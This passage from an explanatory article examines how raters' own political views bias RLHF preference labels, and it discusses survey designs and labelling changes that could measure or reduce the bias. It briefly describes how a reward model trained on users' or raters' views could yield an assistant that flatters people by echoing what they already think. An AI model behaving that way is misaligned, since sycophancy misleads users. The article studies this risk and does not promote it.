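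Raters who share an employer may resemble each other too. The same paper calculates that 1,000 workers in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within groups, provide about as much information as 48 independent workers. Nobody has measured this correlation among people who label AI answers. Researchers should also expect to discard some data. Deans-Browne and colleagues excluded 34 of their 187 participants for failing attention checks.

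### Raters without a settled view

One objection to surveying raters first is that many of them may have no stable opinion to measure. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) make a broad version of this argument in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. They cite the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that when people were asked the same political questions again later, many of their answers had changed almost at random. People often answer to be cooperative, or make up an opinion on the spot from whatever comes to mind.

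Labels can be just as unstable. In the PRISM dataset, one person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 at different times. Another scored the same neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 once and 54 another time, perhaps because it seemed balanced on one day and evasive on the other. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their comparisons of AI answers after three days. They preferred the same answer 73.9% of the time when they had first called it "much better", but only 58.6% of the time when they had called it "slightly better".

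In one dataset that Ghafouri and colleagues analysed, 100 people scored how harmful various prompts were. Dropping the less consistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of the prompts. The more consistent annotators also gave harm scores about 13 points higher on a 100-point scale, so the inconsistency was not just random noise that averages out.

That figure is about the harmfulness of prompts, not choices between answers, and it doesn't show that the reversed verdicts were wrong. Ghafouri and colleagues measured consistency by how much someone's scores varied across prompts on the same theme, compared with that person's scores in general, so a careful annotator who separated mild prompts from serious ones could seem inconsistent. In simulated panels of five, using only the more consistent half of the annotators changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and using only the less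 consistent half changed it on 11. Some of the reversals may therefore come simply from changing who is on the panel.

In the factorial design, an unstable view has the same effect as wrongly guessing a rater's view from their party. It doesn't change the estimated premium, but it shrinks the estimated congruence effect. Researchers can correct for this by surveying raters twice. Suppose the two surveys agree on a rater's side 82% of the time. If errors are independent and equally common on both sides, each survey is right 90% of the time, since (0.9 × 0.9) + (0.1 × 0.1) = 0.82. A true congruence effect of 10 would then be estimated as 8, and dividing 8 by (2 × 0.9) − 1 = 0.8 recovers the true value. Raters who choose "no opinion" need no correction, and they are useful as a separate group because their labels should show the premium without a congruence effect.

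Dropping inconsistent raters is riskier because it would probably leave people with firmer opinions, who may have a larger congruence effect than the raters a company employs. The researchers also couldn't identify inconsistent raters in advance, because neither politics nor demographics usefully predicted inconsistency in Ghafouri and colleagues' data. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5 to 8% of each person's items, with at least 20 other items in between and at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. That requires roughly 190 to 400 items per person. A study with only 20 comparisons per rater falls far short of this, so it could estimate consistency only for the group.

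Raters' preferences may also change as they work. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* proposes that people who label distressing material for long periods come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and validation. The paper has no data from raters, but it gives an illustration in which strain affects 20% of labels and, in those cases, makes raters 15 percentage points more likely to choose the validating answer. That answer would then win 53 times in 100 instead of 50, a margin of 6 points over the other answer. If the validating answer also agreed with the user, strain alone would produce an apparent premium larger than the 4 points in the example. Researchers can guard against this by randomising the order of the prompts, recording how long each person has been working, and comparing early labels with late ones.

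### A measured view is not an assigned one

The researchers assign the prompt's opinion at random, so they can say that it causes the change in raters' choices. They can't say this about the rater's own view, because opponents of the death penalty may differ from supporters in religion, education, age and the news they read, and any of these could affect which answer they prefer. For example, an abolitionist might choose the abolition answer because it mentions mercy, and might like answers that mention mercy on any subject.

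*Estimating Causal Moderation Effects with Randomized Treatments and Non-Randomized Moderators* (Bansak, 2017) treats this problem in general. Showing that an effect differs between two groups doesn't show that changing someone's group would change the effect. To show that it would, researchers have to adjust for the other differences between the groups and assume that they have missed nothing important. In the example, abolitionists and supporters of the death penalty differ by 20 points on the same pair of answers, but it doesn't follow that persuading a supporter to become an abolitionist would move their choices by 20 points.

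Surveying raters on many issues lets researchers compare each rater's choices across issues. Someone might agree with liberals on the death penalty and with conservatives on gun control. If they favour the answer that matches their view on both issues, a general taste for liberal-sounding prose can't be the reason, though a taste tied to one issue still could be.

The limit matters if a company expects to remove the whole difference by changing its raters' minds or telling them to set their opinions aside. It is less of a concern if the company only wants to predict how a different group of raters would label its answers, provided the new raters resemble the old ones in other respects.

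### Changing how companies collect labels

The simplest of several ways a company can limit a congruence effect it finds is to balance the panel. In *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026), 30 people, divided evenly among Republicans, Independents and Democrats, applied each written policy to a set of cases. Raters earned $6 for 40 judgments, or 15 cents per judgment. At that rate, having 30 raters judge each of 1,000 comparisons would cost $4,500, compared with $150 for one rater per comparison.

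The study used its panel to measure disagreement, so it is evidence that such panels are practical, not that they produce better models. A panel balanced by party can also lean one way on particular issues. If 90% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans favoured a policy, a panel with equal numbers of each would be 65% in favour. With a congruence effect of 10 points, the answer supporting the policy would then lead by 3 points on neutral prompts. Balancing the panel on each issue separately avoids this, but it gives a view that few people hold as much weight as one that most people share, so the panel no longer represents the public.

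The company can also give the reward model the rater's view as an input. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* cites two precedents from the labelling of subjective material. Gordon and colleagues' "jury learning" keeps the views of dissenting annotators instead of recording only the majority verdict, and Davani and colleagues found that models of individual annotators can outperform majority voting. The reward model can then, in principle, learn that an abolitionist gives the abolition answer 10 extra points, and the company can remove those points when it scores new answers.

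Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's simulation suggests that this works only if the training data contain raters who disagree with the prompt. The company would also have to store its workers' political opinions, which many workers would reasonably resent. It would then have to decide whose view to enter when a user asks a question, and entering the user's own view would produce an assistant that tells people what they already think.

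A company could instead require that raters on both sides like an answer. The social media platform X does something similar with Community Notes, in which users add corrections to posts and rate each other's notes. According to *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), X estimates a number for each rater from their past ratings, and this number closely tracks political ideology even though nobody has to state their politics. A company could apply the same method to ratings of AI answers.

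Stray and colleagues' figures suggest that requiring support from both sides would remove most of the reward for taking a side. If each of GPT's answers gets the approval score of whichever side liked it less, the balanced answer scores 0.68, the ordinary answer 0.60, and the two one-sided answers 0.48 and 0.47. But this requirement would also penalise a true answer that one side refuses to believe, and it needs several raters per answer. A single ideological number would miss disagreements that don't follow the usual political divide, which may include those over the death penalty.

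The easiest change is to ask separate questions about agreement and quality. A rater who can record "I disagree with this" may feel less need to express disagreement by marking the answer down, though some evidence suggests that people don't keep such judgments separate. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) had five people rate 73 AI responses for sycophancy and for refusing to help. Their scores for sycophancy and for not refusing had a correlation of 0.71, compared with 0.07 for an AI judge's scores. The result is only suggestive because the five raters knew the study's hypotheses and were not independent of it, but people in Stray and colleagues' much larger sample also gave closely related ratings for approval, fairness and bias.

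If raters' opinions still influence their quality scores, a company that trains on those scores will still have the congruence effect. If it subtracts the agreement scores to remove the effect, it may also discard the judgment of raters who disagreed because they knew the answer was wrong. Asking about quality and agreement separately is therefore most useful when the company also surveys raters' opinions first, because it can then check whether supporters and opponents of the death penalty give the same answer the same quality score.
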